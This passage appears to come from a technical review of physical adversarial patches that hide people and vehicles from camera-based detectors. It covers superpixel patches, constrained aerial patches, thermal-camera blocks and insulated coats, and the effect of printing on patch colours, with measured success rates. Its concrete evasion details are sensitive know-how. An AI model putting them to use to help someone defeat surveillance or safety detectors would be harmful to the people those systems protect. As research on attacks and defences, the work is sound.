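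Woo and Lee also printed patches but did not use them to repeat the comparison of weights. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, tried weights from 0 to 150 in physical tests with scale-model aircraft and also found that a middle value worked best. Patches with too little smoothing lost strength after a camera captured them, and too much smoothing made the pattern too simple. The best weight in one experiment may not suit another, because the size of the penalty depends on the number of texels and on whether the attacker sums or averages the differences between them.

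### Superpixel patches

Earlier groups divided a patch into superpixels once, before optimisation, and kept the borders fixed. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (November 2025), Bagley, Meakin and colleagues moved this step into the optimisation loop so that the borders could change along with the colours.

They used an algorithm called SLIC, which groups texels that are close together and similar in colour. Each region has a centre, defined by the average position and average colour of its texels. SLIC assigns each texel to the centre with the smallest distance

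$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the distance in colour, and ω the relative importance of position. It then gives every texel the average colour of its region.

Each texel is assigned entirely to one region. A small change in its colour usually leaves that assignment unchanged and occasionally switches it to another region, so the assignment provides no useful gradient. Bagley and colleagues therefore treated the assignments as fixed within each step. In a region of *n* texels, raising one texel's value by 1 then raises the region's colour by 1/*n*. They derived this with the implicit function theorem, which describes how the solution of an equation shifts when its inputs change. In practice, every texel receives the average gradient of its region. If four texels in a region have gradients of 3, 1, −1 and 1, each receives 1, and the whole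 region changes colour together.

That gradient alone would never move a border, but the texels keep their individual colours underneath, and SLIC regroups them at the next step. As colours change, a texel near a border can end up closer to the neighbouring region's centre and join that region.

After each regrouping, Bagley and colleagues varied the patch's angle, size, brightness, contrast and noise, pasted it onto photographs of people, and adjusted it to lower YOLOv2's highest objectness score. They tested patches with 500 to 4,000 regions. Those with fewer than about 1,000 had little effect. The attack improved abruptly at around 1,000, and more regions brought no further gain.

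A thousand regions is roughly a 32-by-32 grid, so the successful patches were coarse only compared with an unrestricted patch. If the example camera's frame is 640 pixels wide after resizing, a 0.3-metre patch spans 32 pixels at about 3.3 metres. Beyond that distance, each region covers less than one pixel and neighbouring regions start to merge.

Switching off the TV penalty made almost no difference in these digital tests. Single-colour regions already remove most of the variation between adjacent texels, which may be why the penalty had a much larger effect in Woo and Lee's work.

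The table gives YOLOv2's AP with each of the main patches. A lower AP means a stronger attack. AP without a patch is 100 because Bagley and colleagues took the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answer.

| Patch | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random pixels | 92.23 |
| Standard patch, with TV and non-printability penalties | 24.97 |
| Standard patch without the non-printability penalty | 44.60 |
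| Patch grouped into superpixels only after optimisation | 30.64 |
| 4,000 superpixels throughout optimisation | 22.23 |
| 3,600 superpixels throughout optimisation | 16.28 |

Grouping the texels only after optimisation gave a weaker patch than the standard method, perhaps because the grouping erased detail that the patch relied on. When grouping was part of the optimisation loop, the optimiser could adapt to it.

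The superpixel patches lowered AP by 22 to 28 points more than the standard patch without a non-printability penalty, but by only 3 to 9 points more than the full standard patch, which includes the penalty. The first comparison is the closest because Bagley and colleagues also dropped the penalty from the superpixel patches, which they planned to display on a screen.

The larger figure may overstate how well superpixels perform. Removing a penalty raised AP from 24.97 to 44.60, although it should not make a patch weaker on screen. Such a large change in the wrong direction suggests that results vary considerably between optimisation runs, and Bagley and colleagues used only one random seed. The two superpixel patches also differ by 6 points, even though the number of regions supposedly had no effect above 1,000. The settings for the superpixel patches came from a sweep over many combinations,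 which gave that method more chances to produce a strong patch.

#### Tests with a camera

For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, so they could swap patches without moving anything else. They filmed in a laboratory with controlled lighting, from 2 to 9 metres away and at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down, and averaged the detector's highest score in each frame. A black screen and a patch of random noise served as controls.

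The superpixel patches lowered the score more than the standard patch at most distances and angles. This is better evidence than a digital composite because the image passed through a real lens and sensor. But the patches were displayed on a screen, which emits its own light and can show colours that ink on paper can't, so the result is weak evidence of how well superpixel patches would work when printed.

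Bagley and colleagues also compared a superpixel patch with the standard one on real people. Both patches suppressed some detections, but they failed in most frames where the wearer had turned or moved. The poses were only approximately the same, so these trials can't establish which patch was better.

#### Transfer to other detectors

Bagley and colleagues computed every patch on YOLOv2 and then tested the patches digitally on seven other detectors. The table again gives AP.

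| Detector | Random pixels | Standard patch | 4,000 superpixels | 3,600 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 27.47 | 33.91 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 37.73 | 44.20 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 62.36 | 66.48 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 67.70 | 69.14 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 78.26 | 77.83 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 68.86 | 71.11 |
| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 48.89 | 50.61 |

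Superpixels did better than the standard patch on six of the seven detectors, though often by only a few points, and clearly worse on YOLOv5s. The patch with 3,600 superpixels was the stronger of the two on YOLOv2 but the weaker on six of the other detectors. On the large YOLOv5x, even the best patch lowered AP by only about 11 points more than random pixels did. Bagley and colleagues also ran transfer tests with the camera but described the results as not good enough to report.

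### Tighter constraints on aerial patches

Shrestha and colleagues restricted their patches far more severely, and the patches became much weaker. They defined five levels of restriction, each adding a constraint to the one before.

- Level 0 leaves every texel free.
- Level 1 adds a low-pass filter.
- Level 2 adds a TV penalty.
- Level 3 limits the colours to a set of inks.
- Level 4 ties the patch to an existing design, such as a cargo marking, which the optimiser can only recolour within limits.

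An ordinary TV penalty would smooth away the borders of that design, so they reduced the penalty wherever the design has an edge.

The matched comparison used patches 1.2 metres wide on vehicle roofs, with the same model, training images and number of optimisation steps. Between level 0, which was unrestricted, and level 4, the number of values the optimiser could change fell from 196,608 to 378, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.042 to 0.001. The level 4 patch had practically no effect, but the level 0 patch was already weak. A patch of this size is only about 21 pixels wide when the camera looks straight down from 40 metres.

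The free patch had 196,608 values, but an image of it 21 pixels wide contains only about 1,400 colour values. From that height, the constraints therefore cut the number of usable values by a factor of about four rather than 500.

For larger patches, 2.0 metres wide, the ASR in nearly overhead views fell from 0.555 at level 0 to 0.223 at level 4. The restricted patch had 1,386 values and was optimised for 6,000 steps, compared with 3,000 for the free patch. The design's cells also differed in size between the two runs. These differences make it hard to attribute the size of the drop to any one constraint. But extra optimisation would normally help the restricted patch, which makes the direction of the result more credible.

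A restriction may look harmless, or even helpful, because the optimiser stopped before the free patch could benefit from its freedom. In a preliminary sweep of 400 steps, success peaked at level 2, with smoothing but no limits on colour. Shrestha and colleagues discounted that result because 400 steps are too few to optimise so many free values, and they did not see the peak at 3,000 steps. In another test, after 1,000 steps, a free patch had an ASR of 0.171 and a level-4 patch 0.147. That difference is not much larger than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was about 0.018.

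With 3,000 steps and the full set of test views, a free 2.0-metre patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.265, and a restricted (level-4) patch had 0.127. The restricted patch's result may be slightly low by chance, because three runs of the same method averaged 0.147. A plain grey square of the same size reached 0.082. Subtracting this leaves a net ASR of 0.183 for the free patch and 0.045 for the restricted one. Shrestha and colleagues normally used the unoptimised cargo design as their control, which reached only 0.001. Against that control, the restricted patch's net ASR is 0.126, almost three times as high as against the grey square.

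### One frame or every frame

A patch is much easier to optimise for a single view than for many. Shrestha and colleagues showed this by computing a separate 2.0-metre patch for each of 24 overhead views of two pickup trucks. They compared these single-frame patches with universal patches trained on 855 views of seven other vehicles. The target was again SegFormer-B0, so they could also count how many vehicle pixels outside the patch were no longer detected.

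| Patch | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels lost beneath the patch | Vehicle pixels lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame, free | 1.000 | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| Single-frame, printable | 1.000 | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Universal, free | 0.583 | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Universal, printable | 0.417 | 25.2% | 3.0% |

Both kinds of single-frame patch succeeded every time, so even the heavily restricted pattern could hide one truck in one image. The optimisation took only 300 steps and did not account for random transformations or printing. Shrestha and colleagues tested each patch on the same image they had used to compute it, so these success rates are upper bounds rather than estimates for a realistic attack.

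Every attack succeeded with both kinds of patch, so the success rates don't reflect the difference in their effect. The free single-frame patches removed 47.0 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the covered area, while the printable ones removed 26.2 per cent.

Requiring one pattern to work everywhere weakened the patch much more. The free universal patch succeeded in 14 of the 24 views and the printable one in 10. A difference of four views is too small to estimate precisely how much printability weakens a patch, but both patches had lost nearly all of their effect beyond the area they covered. After 1,000 steps, a free universal patch removed only 3.3 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside that area in its training images and 2.2 per cent in new ones, so the loss wasn't simply a failure to generalise to new vehicles.

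The comparison also explains why some demonstrations look much more dramatic than others. A picture in which a small patch makes a whole vehicle disappear from the model's output may come from an attack fitted to that picture. It is weak evidence of how well a single printed patch would work as the camera moves.

### Why the results differ

The experiments do not all isolate coarseness, so their results are less contradictory than they first appear.

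| Comparison | Result | How well matched |
|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, with and without TV | 79–81% and 33% score reduction at the best weights and at zero | Only the TV weight changed; digital tests only |
| Bagley and colleagues, superpixels and standard patch without the non-printability penalty | AP of 16–22 and 45 | Same penalties; one random seed |
| Bagley and colleagues, superpixels and full standard patch | AP of 16–22 and 25 | The non-printability penalty also differed |
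| Shrestha and colleagues, free and restricted 1.2-metre patches | ASR of 0.042 and 0.001 | Same optimisation budget, but four constraints changed together |
| Shrestha and colleagues, free and restricted 2.0-metre patches | ASR of 0.555 and 0.223 | Unequal optimisation budgets |
| Shrestha and colleagues, free and printable single-frame patches | ASR of 1.000 for both | Same budget and placement; no simulated printing |
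| Shrestha and colleagues, free and printable universal patches | ASR of 0.583 and 0.417 | Only the printable patch had to withstand simulated printing |

The number of regions probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Bagley and colleagues' best patches had 3,600 and 4,000 regions, or about 11,000 to 12,000 colour values. Even their 1,000-region threshold corresponds to 3,000 values, more than twice as many as Shrestha and colleagues allowed in their larger restricted patch. By that threshold, both of the restricted aerial patches should be weak. The threshold can't carry over exactly, because the models and targets differ, but both sets of results are consistent with mild simplification weakening a patch only slightly and severe simplification weakening it much more.

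The baselines also differ. Bagley and colleagues' standard patches already had a TV penalty, so their test compares two kinds of simplified patch. Shrestha and colleagues started from completely free texels, then restricted the colours, design and detail. Their results measure the combined effect of these restrictions, so they can't show how much the patch would have weakened if it had been coarse but free to use any colour.

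If fine texture helps only at short range, as Cheng and colleagues argued, limiting a patch to coarse regions should weaken it much more on a nearby person than on a distant one, who appears smaller in the image. Aerial patches should therefore suffer least from losing fine detail. They still became much weaker, which suggests that the limits on colour and design, or the loss of coarse shapes along with the fine texture, caused much of the loss in effectiveness.

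## Can a few plain blocks fool a thermal camera?

Patches for thermal cameras have to be coarse because it is difficult to hold a fine pattern of heat on a person's clothing. They therefore show how well an attack can work with a few plain shapes and no colour. The attack fools the detector that processes the camera's images, which in most of these experiments is a pedestrian detector.

### What a thermal camera records

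A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so it needs no daylight or lamp. In its grey image, a brighter pixel usually means a warmer surface. On a cool night, a pedestrian appears as a pale figure against a darker street. A printed pattern nearly disappears because the ink is at the same temperature as the paper around it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* that a thermal image has one channel instead of three and far less texture than an ordinary photograph.

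Heat spreads through materials, which softens any border between warm and cold. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give this and the low resolution of thermal sensors as reasons why fine patterns fail. One camera used in these experiments has 160 × 120 thermal pixels, less than 1 per cent of the number in a full-HD video frame. If it had a 45-degree field of view, a person 1.75 metres tall would span about 84 pixels at 4 metres, and a block 21 centimetres wide would span about 10.

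A pad has roughly one temperature, so it appears to a thermal camera as a single shade of grey. An attacker can choose only the number, size, shape and position of the pads, and whether each one is warmer or colder than the body.

### Bulbs and insulating squares

The 2021 attack used a board about 35 centimetres wide that carried small light bulbs. In a thermal image, each bulb is a bright spot that fades away from its centre. Zhu and colleagues measured one and described it with a Gaussian function:

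$$g(x,y) = s\,\exp\left(-\frac{(x-a)^2 + (y-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The measurement fixes the brightness *s* and the spread σ, so the optimiser can change only the position of the centre, (*a*, *b*). A board with 22 bulbs therefore has 44 adjustable values.

In digital composites, this pattern lowered the AP of the detector YOLOv3 by 64 points, while a blank patch of the same size lowered it by 30. An unrestricted grey pattern, which could not be built from bulbs, lowered it by 75. The restriction removed nearly all of the adjustable values but weakened the attack by only about 10 points. On video of the real board, AP fell by 34 points, compared with 15 for a blank board. The pattern's advantage over a blank therefore shrank from 34 points in the composites to about 20 on video.

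A year later, in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) replaced the bulbs with squares of insulation arranged like a QR code. Each cell of the grid was either insulated, so that it looked dark to the camera, or left warm. Because this binary choice has no useful gradient, they optimised the probability that each cell would be dark and rounded the result at the end. They repeated the pattern across a whole garment so that part of it was visible from any side.

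The number of cells also mattered. A 20-by-20 grid lowered YOLOv3's AP by 87.7 points, and a 10-by-10 grid lowered it by 64.9. Finer grids, up to 50 by 50, lowered it by 83 to 86 points. As with superpixel patches in visible light, the attack seems to weaken considerably below some minimum number of regions and to gain little above it.

| Pattern | Fall in AP, digital | Fall in AP, real clothing |
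|---|---|---|
| Optimised cells | 87.7 | 64.6 |
| Random cells | 57.9 | 28.3 |
| Uniformly cold | 30.1 | 22.8 |

Random cells reduced detection more than a uniformly cold surface did, which suggests that breaking up the body's warm shape matters more than hiding its heat. Someone in fully insulated clothing still has a warm head and hands around a dark torso, and the detector could often recognise that as a person.

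### How HOTCOLD Block chooses its blocks

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, simplified the pattern further, to a few warm or cold pads that a person can wear under clothing. They drew each block on a 3-by-3 grid and recorded its shape as nine ones and zeros. A plus sign, for example, is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Nine cells allow 512 (2⁹) combinations, including the empty one. All the blocks in a design share the same shape, but each has its own two position coordinates, so a design with *m* blocks has 9 + 2*m* adjustable values. That is 17 for four blocks and 23 for seven. An unrestricted grey patch of 300 by 300 texels has 90,000.

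The search tries to minimise

$$L = V + \lambda\,\Delta\!\left(\frac{n\,m\,l^2}{9}\right)$$

where *V* is the detector's score for the person, *n* is the number of filled cells in the shape, and *l* is the side length of the full 3-by-3 grid. The expression in brackets is the total area of the blocks. Δ stands for any increase in that area and is zero when the area shrinks, so the search adds a cell only if doing so lowers the score enough to justify it. The weight λ sets how much is enough.

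Wei and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation to find a good design. The method starts with 100 random designs and scores each one by running the detector. Each design then moves partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best design the swarm has found. The method repeats these steps without calculating a gradient, so the attacker needs to see the detector's scores but not its internal workings.

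Trial and error would be hopeless for an ordinary patch, because an attacker who changes 90,000 texels at random and sees the score fall cannot tell which changes helped. A few plain blocks can be described with about 20 values, so a modest number of trials covers a useful share of the possible designs. Moving a large block by a pixel also changes little, so many nearby designs have similar effects.

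Hu and colleagues class HOTCOLD as a method that fits its blocks to each image. Its digital results are therefore closer to those of Shrestha and colleagues' single-frame patches than to those of their universal ones, and probably overstate how well one fixed arrangement could work as a person moves.

### Where the blocks go, and how much they cover

Wei and colleagues tested designs with one to seven blocks at six sizes, on 377 thermal images containing 598 people. They compared the optimised blocks with randomly placed blocks and with a "manual-random" control, in which someone adjusted the random positions so that the blocks did not overlap. The table gives selected attack success rates against the detector YOLOv5 and the largest area the blocks could cover on a person 1.75 metres tall.

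| Blocks | Side, as share of height | Largest total area | Random | Manual-random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 m² | 7.0% | 2.6% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.10 m² | 10.1% | 9.9% | 38.3% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.18 m² | 17.8% | 23.9% | 40.4% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.18 m² | 19.1% | 19.8% | 57.4% |
| 7 | 14% | 0.42 m² | 45.1% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| 7 | 16% | 0.55 m² | 64.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |

A single block rarely hides anyone, even when it is 28 centimetres wide and in the best position the search found. Seven blocks of that size succeed nine times out of ten, but optimisation contributes little to this. Keeping random blocks from overlapping raises their success rate from 64.6 to 88.4 per cent and requires no access to the detector. Optimising the blocks' shape and position adds another 1.5 points, which could be chance. Seven full squares of this size would have about the same total area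 as the front of an adult's body.

Optimisation matters most for mid-sized blocks. With six blocks whose sides are 10 per cent of the person's height, it raises the success rate from about 20 per cent to 57.4 per cent. With five blocks whose sides are 8 per cent of the person's height, it almost quadruples the rate. These blocks are large enough to affect the detector but too small to cover most of the body, so it matters which parts they cover.

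The search doesn't always find the best arrangement. At a side length of 14 per cent, six optimised blocks reached 82.2 per cent, but seven reached only 71.0 per cent. Seven blocks can reproduce any six-block design if two of them overlap exactly, so the seven-block search probably stopped well short of the best result. The table may therefore understate the value of optimisation for large blocks.

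Large random blocks had a strong effect, which seems at odds with the fully insulated garment lowering AP by only 23 points. A likely reason is that a pasted square can change the person's outline by covering the head or legs and extending past the edge of the body. A garment leaves most of that outline intact.

Wei and colleagues also compared HOTCOLD with the earlier designs, using patterns of similar total area. Four blocks lowered YOLOv5's AP by 51.8 points, the bulb pattern by 9.5 and the QR pattern by 24.1. This comparison should carry little weight, because the bulb and QR patterns had lowered AP by 64 and 88 points in their inventors' tests, which used YOLOv3 and different images and patch sizes.

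### Simpler shapes and less searching

Later designs used other shapes. In *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023), Hu, Yao and colleagues used rectangles that could be hot or cold and turned to any angle. They searched for a design with differential evolution, which combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps those that lower the detector's score. The chosen design had seven blocks, each with a length of 12 per cent of the width of the box around the person.

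In digital tests, this design had a success rate of 49.2 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for random blocks. Across all 42 combinations of size and number, optimisation never added more than 9 percentage points. It had a larger effect on AP, which was 39.8 with optimised blocks and 57.4 with random ones, but random blocks were still enough to cause most of the misses.

The attack's success depended heavily on contrast. When Hu and colleagues varied the blocks' shade of grey, the success rate ranged from 74 per cent for nearly black blocks to 28 per cent for a shade close to the pedestrians' own.

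Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, tried two lines, a triangle and an ellipse. Four numbers describe the ellipse: two for its centre and one for each axis. The ellipse hid every person in the digital tests after an average of 2.6 attempts, while the triangle needed 113. If the second or third ellipse usually works, there is little to optimise. Even in the least effective shade, which was close to the pedestrians' own, the ellipse succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Since contrast can't explain that result, the ellipse may have been big enough to replace most of the person's visible features.

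The strongest evidence that shape matters comes from a patch designed to fool detectors on both ordinary and thermal cameras. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues reasoned that both kinds of camera can record an outline, although each also records things the other can't. They used plain patches that look white to an ordinary camera and cold to a thermal one, and optimised only their outlines. The search moves points around the edge of each patch and joins them with smooth curves. It scores each shape against whichever detector is further from being fooled, so a shape can't score well by fooling only one.

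Two such patches fooled both YOLOv3 detectors on 73.3 per cent of 120 image pairs. Circles, squares, triangles and other ordinary shapes of the same size and in the same place averaged 5.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the ordinary shapes, because the positions had been chosen to suit the optimised outlines and success required fooling both detectors. But the thermal results alone also differ widely: AP fell by 74 points with the optimised outlines and by 12 with the others. The optimised outlines were fitted to individual images, and shifting them by five pixels reduced success to 55 per cent.

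### Tests with real cameras

The five designs from 2022 to 2024 all worked on real people, at least in part, and two groups published further tests in 2026. Hu and colleagues optimised one cold pattern for everyone instead of fitting it to each image. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) arranged 36 insulating squares, each 6 centimetres wide, around a coat in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. The table leaves out the QR-pattern clothing, because its results are reported above as falls in AP, and the cross-modal patch, because it has to fool two cameras at once.

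| Design | Thermal pixels | Distance | Images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, HOTCOLD blocks | 160 × 120 | Up to 4 m | 112 | Over 90% at 1 and 2 m, falling to about 34% |
| Hu and colleagues, hot and cold rectangles | 352 × 264 | 3.8–8.6 m | Not reported | 41–100%, depending on distance and angle |
| Tiliwalidi and colleagues, simple shapes | 160 × 120 | 2–6 m | Not reported | 61% for lines, 61% for a triangle, 96% for an ellipse |
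| Hu and colleagues, universal cold pattern | 384 × 288 | 4.8–8.4 m | 232 | 93% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 36 small squares | 640 × 480 | 3–7 m | 6,000, including controls | 80% indoors, 77% outdoors |

HOTCOLD's 112 images came from eight videos, sampled once a second. Wei and colleagues thought the decline with distance occurred because the camera's low resolution visibly distorted the blocks.

The hot and cold rectangles hid more than 80 per cent of targets in 21 of the 28 combinations of distance and angle. They hid every target at all seven angles at 3.8 metres, and the worst result was 40.8 per cent, at 5.4 metres. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the AP values beside them. At one position the attack supposedly hid 86.4 per cent of targets while AP remained at 100, which can't happen if both numbers describe the same people.

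The tests of simple shapes also gave some odd results. The lines and the triangle worked better at 6 metres than at 2, the opposite of the usual pattern. Adding them to the ellipse reduced its average success from 96 to 56 per cent, although covering more of the body is unlikely to make a person easier to detect. The results probably varied a good deal from one recording to the next.

Several of the attacks also worked better in front of a camera than in digital tests. The hot and cold rectangles succeeded 49 per cent of the time in digital tests and 93 per cent in front views of real people. For the universal cold pattern, success rose from 62 to 93 per cent. Capture by a camera normally weakens a patch, so the volunteers may have been easier to hide than the pedestrians in the datasets, or the real pads may have covered more of the body. Testing a volunteer with randomly placed pads would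 have helped to explain the difference, but only one of the five tests in the table, the one with 36 small squares, included this control.

The cross-modal patch worked less well as conditions moved away from those it was designed for. It succeeded in 73.5 per cent of frames from directly in front at 4 metres, 71 per cent at 6 metres, and 46.5 per cent when the camera was 30 degrees to the side. Each figure comes from about 200 frames of a single 20-second recording, so the frames are far from independent.

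### Sharper cameras and newer detectors

The 36-square coat is the best test of whether plain blocks still work against better equipment. Zhu and colleagues used it against YOLOv9, a much newer detector than YOLOv3, and filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot. They also filmed each volunteer in an ordinary coat and in one with 36 randomly placed squares.

| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
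| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Squares at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Squares in optimised positions | 80.1% | 76.9% |

These rates include people whom the detector would have missed in any clothing, but there were few of them, since it rarely missed people in the ordinary coat. Subtracting the random layout's success rate leaves a net attack success of about 54 percentage points both indoors and outdoors. The arrangement clearly mattered, and coverage can't explain the result, because the 12 squares on the front of the coat cover 0.04 square metres, less than a tenth of the area of HOTCOLD's seven largest blocks.

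Adding insulation improved the attack only up to a point. In digital tests, the success rate rose from 22 per cent with six squares to 86 per cent with 36, then fell to 84 per cent with 60. Enlarging the squares from 6 to 12 centimetres reduced the success rate to 78 per cent. This agrees with the earlier finding that a uniformly cold garment hides people poorly.

A sharper camera may help this kind of attack. With a 45-degree field of view, a 6-centimetre square at 5 metres spans about 9 pixels on a sensor 640 pixels wide, but only about 2 on one 160 pixels wide. On the coarser sensor, neighbouring squares would start to merge and an attacker would need larger blocks. Distance still limits the attack even at higher resolution. The coat's success rate stayed above 78 per cent from 3 to 8 metres, then dropped quickly.

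Posture and hot weather also limit the attack. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the success rate fell from 81 to 61 per cent because the arms covered part of the pattern. In weather above about 30 degrees Celsius, the insulated squares approach body temperature and the pattern fades.

The attack's success also depends on which detector the coat was designed to fool. The coat optimised for YOLOv9 succeeded 42 per cent of the time against YOLOv11 and 19 per cent against DINO, a transformer-based detector. A second coat, optimised against three detectors together, raised these rates to 63 and 57 per cent. Earlier groups had found DETR, another transformer-based detector, especially resistant. HOTCOLD hid only 4.5 per cent of people from it, and Wei and colleagues suggested that the transformer architecture itself might offer protection. In digital tests, however, the second coat's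 pattern fooled DETR 81 per cent of the time, which weakens that idea, though one of the three detectors used to optimise it was a relative of DETR.

Retraining a detector on images that contain the blocks gives mixed results. After Wei and colleagues did this, YOLOv5's AP under attack was 91.6, close to its 94.9 on clean images. Hu and colleagues reduced the success rate of their universal pattern from 86 to 28 per cent, but a new pattern optimised against the retrained detector succeeded 37 per cent of the time. For the 36-square coat, retraining YOLOv9 lowered the success rate in digital tests only from 86 to 75 per cent. Hu and colleagues used five altered images for every clean one, while Zhu and colleagues used one for every nine clean ones. When Zhu and colleagues tried larger shares of images with randomly placed squares, the detector's AP on ordinary pedestrians fell by more than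 10 per cent.

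## What does printing do to a patch's colours and strength?

A patch for an ordinary camera can lose colours when it is printed, because the optimiser can use any colour a screen can show, but a printer can make only some of them. Thermal patches avoid this problem because they don't use colour.

### Gamut and colour difference

A screen makes colours by emitting red, green and blue light, while printed inks absorb part of the light that falls on white paper. Ordinary ink can't make the page brighter than bare paper, and strong ink darkens it, so the most vivid greens and blues on a screen often have no printed equivalent. The range of colours that a given printer and material can reproduce is called their gamut.

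When a design contains a colour outside the gamut, the printing software substitutes one inside it. It may clip, which moves each unprintable colour to the edge of the gamut and leaves the others alone. Or it may compress, which pulls all the colours inward. Suppose three neighbouring blocks have saturations of 60, 80 and 100, and the printer can print at most 60. Clipping prints all three at 60, so the borders between them may disappear. Compression might print them at 36, 48 and 60, which keeps the borders, with less contrast, but dulls the first block even though it was already printable.

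To measure the error, colour scientists use a colour space called CIELAB. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* from blue to yellow. The distance from grey is called chroma:

$$C^{*} = \sqrt{(a^{*})^2 + (b^{*})^2}$$

The colour difference ΔE was originally the straight-line distance between two colours in this space. A later formula, CIEDE2000, adjusts the distance to fit human vision better. Black and white are 100 apart. As a rough guide, people can just notice a ΔE of 1 when two colours are side by side, and a ΔE of 10 is obvious at a glance. The scale is based on human vision, so a large ΔE doesn't necessarily mean a detector will respond differently.

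### How far printed colours move

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each colour with the one they had requested. The median colour difference (ΔE) was 14.4, about the difference between greys with pixel values of 119 and 160. For one colour in twenty, it was about 25 or more. Mean chroma, a measure of vividness, fell by nearly half, from 60.1 to 32.7. Scanning the chart excluded the effects of the scene's lighting and the attack camera, but the figures come from only one printer and material.

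In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned an adversarial pattern and found an average error of 22.9 per pixel. The faint whole-face changes they had computed averaged only 1.7, less than a tenth of that error. Printing would therefore obscure such changes, though a bold patch can tolerate more error.

Shao simulated colour errors by randomly changing pixel values by up to a set percentage. With errors of up to 20 per cent, the unrestricted patch's success rate fell only from 89.4 to 83.3 per cent, but that of the patch with the narrowest brightness range fell from 74.2 to 27.3 per cent. These errors may be milder than a real printer's. Random errors in neighbouring pixels partly cancel when a camera or model averages them, whereas a printer shifts every copy of a colour in roughly the same direction. The simulated errors are also smaller, since a ΔE of 14.4 changes a mid-grey's pixel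 value by about a third.

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues printed 20 photographs, laid paper patches over the figures and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" worked only slightly better than large posters, and less well than digital simulations. Since the printouts seemed faithful, the team attributed most of the loss to pixelation, compression and the camera's processing rather than to printing. This evidence is indirect, because every paper doll was both printed and photographed. Running the detector on a scan of the print would come closer to isolating the printer's effect.

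The print's surface also affects its colours. Dry Creek Photo, a service that measures printers' colours, explains that matte paper reflects some light towards the viewer from every angle, which makes its darkest black lighter. Glossy paper can reach a deeper black but produces highlights. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) used photo paper instead of ordinary paper to keep the colours closer to the design, but this choice doesn't show how much the type of paper affects an attack.

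Measurements on fabric are harder to interpret. *DOEPatch* (2023) compares the distribution of hues in a patch before and after it was printed 30 centimetres wide on a white cotton T-shirt. According to the paper, a printability penalty greatly reduced the colour loss. But a bright red and a dull red can have the same hue, so the comparison could miss the loss of vividness that Shrestha and colleagues measured. The print also had a lower total variation (TV) than the design, perhaps because neighbouring colours had moved closer together.

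*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) compares saturation and brightness as well as hue, using a photograph of a patch printed on standard paper. The photograph combines errors from the printer, the lighting and the camera. None of these tests measured how sunlight, washing or wear changes a print.

### Penalising unprintable colours

Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score (NPS) to discourage colours that a printer can't make. For a patch colour $\hat{p}$ and a list *P* of printable colours, it is

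$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

Each texel's score is the product of the distances between its colour and each colour on a list of printable colours, so the score is zero if the texel's colour is on the list. The attacker adds up the scores of all the texels and includes the total in the objective.

For example, a list might contain three colours, with red, green and blue values from 0 to 1: a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), a light grey (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and a dark grey (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The distances from a pure red (1, 0, 0) to these colours are 0.41, 1.28 and 0.91, so its NPS is their product, about 0.48. Changing the pure red to (0.7, 0.2, 0.25), which is close to the dull red, lowers the score to about 0.03.

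Multiplying the distances can make the score misleadingly low when the list is long. A colour 0.5 away from each of 30 listed colours scores about one billionth, even though it is close to none of them. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives a version that avoids this by using only the squared distance to the nearest printable colour.

A more serious weakness is that a patch can score well and still print badly if the list of colours describes a different printer. Shrestha and colleagues point out that attackers typically use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer. They extend the criticism to Sharif and colleagues, which seems unfair, because that group had printed a palette on its own printer, photographed it and reduced the results to 30 colours. Later work is often less specific about the printer. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*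 (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé describe the score as a measure of how well "a common printer" can represent the patch's colours. The score is still used as a penalty, for example in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025).

The penalty also appeared to help when the patch was not printed. In digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, the standard patch was much stronger with the penalty than without it.

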